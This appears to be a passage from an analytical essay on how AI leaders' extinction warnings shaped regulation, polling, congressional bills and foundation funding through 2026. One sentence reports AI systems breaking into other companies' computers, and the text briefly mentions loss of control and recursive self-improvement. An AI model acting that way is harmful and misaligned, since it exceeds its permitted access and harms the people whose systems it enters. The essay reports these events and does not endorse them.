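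The EU's AI Act imposes more duties, and its effects on competition are mixed. Yew and Judge describe how Google asked the drafters to leave open-source software out of the law's scope, and how the final law exempts much of it. The French company Mistral also lobbied for an exemption. These concessions helped companies that release their models openly, and Meta, which had dismissed the talk of extinction, gained more from them than Anthropic did. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, well before most of the warnings.

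American limits on selling advanced chips to China are the clearest case of a rule that holds back the frontier companies' competitors. They help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Huang complains. But the US government introduced them in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and gave mainly military reasons. The Trump administration moved to loosen the limits in January 2026 despite Amodei's warnings.

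In 2026 the federal government intervened mostly against the companies that had been giving the warnings. It briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and delayed one of OpenAI's. The voluntary White House accord in September put no burden on companies that hadn't signed it.

The largest AI companies have benefited most when proposed rules failed. Congress never created the licences that Altman requested in 2023, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Both outcomes spared OpenAI, Google and Meta the cost of binding safety rules. The companies that lobbied against SB 1047 cited innovation and American competitiveness, not the risk of extinction.

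## What do the warnings do to public opinion and politics?

Companies that lobby against regulation talk to legislators about innovation, but legislators also answer to voters, who keep hearing AI leaders say the technology could kill them. Researchers can measure whether a warning changes people's minds more easily than whether it sells AI, because they can show the warning to some people and not to others.

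### Can a warning change people's minds?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

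People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and could have been due to chance.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a longer warning, with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. In one passage, participants read that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

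Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The factor favored a change by about 147,000 to 1 for opinions on AI's effect on society and 37 to 1 for opinions on safety testing. The results were inconclusive for loss of control, one of the main dangers AI leaders warn about. Readers hardly changed their views on whether AI would replace human workers.

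The result for safety testing is less convincing than the result for society. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so people may have sounded less confident partly because the questions had changed. They asked the question about society in the same words both times.

The other 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, including how people divided the blame for harm between an AI system, its developer and its user. This is some evidence against Luccioni and LaCroix's worry that talk of "rogue" agents shifts blame from a company to its software. But the articles did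 not describe an accident, and reading one text may have less effect than years of headlines.

A live event at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have had a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from Kestin, who teaches physics, for about 35, and then took questions. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

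The jump was smaller than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both surveys chose the same range each time.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and about half of the roughly 180 people there didn't complete both surveys. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors.

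These studies measured opinions immediately after the warning, so they can't show whether the effect lasted. They also didn't test warnings from AI leaders. Participants read news-style texts or listened to a man who wants to stop the AI industry. Altman's knowledge of the technology might make the same warning more persuasive, but his interest in selling it might make it less so.

People who become more worried don't necessarily do anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the story to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

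### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The paper *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial and quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Many critics of the industry agree with *Nature* that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms like bias, fraud and surveillance.

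If warnings distract individual readers from present harms, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this, and the table compares people who read about extinction with those who read nothing.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
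| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they happen (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are increases, but only the +0.18 is clearly more than chance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for their many comparisons. The one sign of distraction, −0.42, narrowly fails the same test and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Judging by the p-value reported for that experiment, any real fall was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

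Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care much less about present harms. But the experiments didn't study legislators, foundations or newspapers, whose limited time, money and space make it harder for them to address both issues than for a person to worry about both. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the distraction claim contested and leave open whether warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

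Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the critics' case precisely. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their proposals on future AI.

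If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these effects. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. They point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk. If warnings of extinction had taken over his agenda, he should have been more willing to sign that bill.

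This is a good reply to the whole argument, but few critics rely on every part of it. Those who claim only that executives dominate the debate could still be right even if the claim about investment is wrong. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, the money a developer spends removing bias from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer.

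Governments still addressed present harms after the extinction statement, which mostly counts against the critics. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months later, covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. That is a reasonable division of work, but it left present harms with little of the world leaders' time together.

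Foundations also kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these funding decisions may predate the warnings.

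The evidence about the press is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data suggesting that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction spread, but those data don't show which stories editors dropped.

None of this shows what governments and foundations would have done if AI leaders had said nothing. A better test would count the hearings and news articles about present harms in the weeks after a prominent warning and compare the totals with those from ordinary weeks. September 2026 would be a good month to study, since so many warnings came at once.

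### How popular are AI and its leaders?

More Americans dislike AI than like it in nearly every recent poll. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that chose respondents at random, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for. All five found more negative views than positive. The table combines some of Roser's figures with polls from NBC News (2026), Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which reports an AP-NORC poll.

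| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News | 27 February to 3 March | Feelings towards AI | 26% positive, 27% neutral, 46% negative |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | Will AI do more good or more harm? | 34% good, 55% harm |
| Pew | 22–28 June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% excited, 52% concerned, 37% equally both |
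| Quinnipiac | September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Navigator | 1–5 October | Opinion of AI | 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 2% "extremely good", 17% "extremely bad" |

Poll results depend partly on wording. Over a third of people chose the middle answer Pew offered, which helps explain why so few said they were mainly excited. Roser concludes from the September Quinnipiac poll that 73% of Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. But someone who puts the chance of that at 1% could honestly say they are somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do.

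An NBC poll asked registered voters to rate AI alongside politicians, institutions and other names. AI's score, the positive share minus the negative share, was −20, between the immigration enforcement agency ICE at −18 and the Democratic Party at −22. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% of voters in the same poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. NBC had no earlier reading for AI, so the much-quoted 26% positive share doesn't show that AI had become less popular.

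The people who run AI companies aren't popular either. Pew reported in December that few Americans are confident that tech company leaders will act in the public's best interests (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). In August, CNBC and Generation Lab published a poll that asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Only 24% trusted Amodei, compared with 31% for Altman and 30% for Musk (TechSpot, *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine executives, at 35% (Wilkins, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, 2026).

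Amodei has argued that honesty about risk may help a company's credibility. If it does, the effect was too small to put him ahead of Altman or Nadella with young adults. But young adults may not know who he is. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31% of adults were unfamiliar with Altman, and Amodei is probably less famous. His company does better. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible brands in the Axios Harris Poll.

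### Did the warnings make AI unpopular?

American opinion of AI has worsened since AI leaders began warning about it more often. In November 2021, Pew found that about twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. By June 2026, more than five times as many were. (The earlier question described AI slightly differently.) But much else changed in those years, including what AI could do and how many people used it.

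Shifts in public opinion don't match the timing of the warnings very well. Gallup found that attitudes to AI improved for two years after the extinction statement of 2023, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. It recorded the cooling in May, before the break-ins and resignations that summer and autumn. Navigator also found AI more popular in early October, shortly after the leaders called for a slowdown, than in September, when 42% of people viewed it favourably and 51% unfavourably.

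Other polls suggest the warnings may have had some effect. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey taken on 18–21 September, within two weeks of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. But people were also hearing about AI systems that had broken into other companies' computers, and a poll can't separate the effect of warnings from that of the events that prompted them.

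Americans also have reasons to dislike AI that have nothing to do with extinction. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reported in April that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. AI leaders' predictions about jobs may have added to that second fear. If their warnings have made AI less popular, the warnings about jobs are a more likely reason than those about extinction.

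More than 60% of Americans also opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to an Annenberg poll cited by Common Dreams (2026). The article quotes Amodei's explanation for the distrust, that people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". That explanation would also apply to technology companies that have never warned about anything.

Party loyalty also affects opinions of AI. In the September YouGov survey, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, but the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026, according to Axios. Voters in both parties could hear the same warnings, so the warnings alone don't explain why their views diverged. Axios links the change partly to the new president. Trump has been friendlier to the industry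 than Biden was, which may have made his opponents more suspicious of it.

### Congress after the September resignations

After Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz called for guardrails, and the Trump administration ruled out a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that goes much further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected to the bill's reach in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law.

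Sanders and Casar took the leaders' warnings more literally than the leaders do. If a technology could kill everyone and the people building it have no plan for controlling it, a ban is an obvious response. Altman and Amodei ask for a slowdown that would let their companies continue, but the people they persuade that the danger is real may support a different remedy.

The two sides may be getting closer. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. Amodei's legislative proposal that month was similar, and included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But in early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

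The warnings also annoyed some of the politicians they were meant to persuade. In October, Axios reported complaints from both parties that AI executives were sending mixed messages. Altman, for example, sounded more willing to slow down when speaking to the UN Security Council than when speaking to his own staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of the same Massachusetts bill. A legislator who wants to act on the warnings has to work out which position the companies will support when there is a vote.

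Mixed messages also give politicians who would rather not regulate AI an excuse. A senator can say the industry hasn't made up its mind, even though Congress doesn't need the industry's agreement to pass a law.

### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026, someone attacked Altman's home, and people argued over whether AI rhetoric had contributed. That month OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their language.

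A frightening warning could plausibly help push an unstable person towards violence. But the persuasion experiments can't show this, because they measured small changes in the average opinions of thousands of ordinary people. A great many people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. To find out whether rhetoric contributed to a particular attack, investigators would need to know what the attacker had read and believed, and whether they had other grievances.

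People who make this argument also tend not to distinguish between the sources of the warnings. AI leaders have said that AI could cause extinction, and so have independent scientists and campaigners who want the companies stopped. Newspapers repeat all of their warnings. Even if investigators showed that fear of extinction had influenced the attacker, it would be hard to tell whose warning was responsible.

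Lehane's request was a reasonable way to protect people from harm, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, because a company preparing to sell shares benefits when people speak more gently about its product. If the danger is real, the public would be less informed if people stopped describing it. Speakers can lower the risk of violence without hiding the danger by condemning attacks and explaining what people can lawfully do about AI. Violence against one executive would do little to make AI safer, since his company and its competitors would carry on.

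### Did the companies benefit?

Public alarm helps AI companies only if it leads to policies they can accept. The White House accord of September was such a policy. It let six companies show that they had responded to public concern, and it bound them only "morally". If they had wanted to use the alarm to avoid a law, they would have hoped for roughly this kind of accord, though Amodei later proposed a law.

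The public's preference for slowing AI without stopping it also suits Altman and Amodei, who want all the leading companies to slow down together. But nobody has organised such a slowdown, and the administration has not changed its mind, even though 64% of Americans say AI is moving too fast.

Other effects have been bad for business. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes a serious problem for companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, since local opposition can delay a data center for years. The bill to ban superintelligence would be worse still. OpenAI has said it is working towards superintelligence, so the bill would outlaw its main goal.

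Meta and the backers of Leading the Future spent heavily on the 2026 elections, which suggests they did not think public fear of AI was helping them.

Anthropic has more reason to welcome public concern, because it is paying for a campaign on the other side. But that concern could also hurt the company, since voters who fear AI have no obvious reason to make an exception for Claude. Amodei knew this when he published his November essay, after nearly a year of bad polls. He may have thought the danger was serious enough to warn about even if doing so made Anthropic unpopular. He may also have calculated that Anthropic can do well without being popular, since most people polled will never decide which AI model a large company buys.
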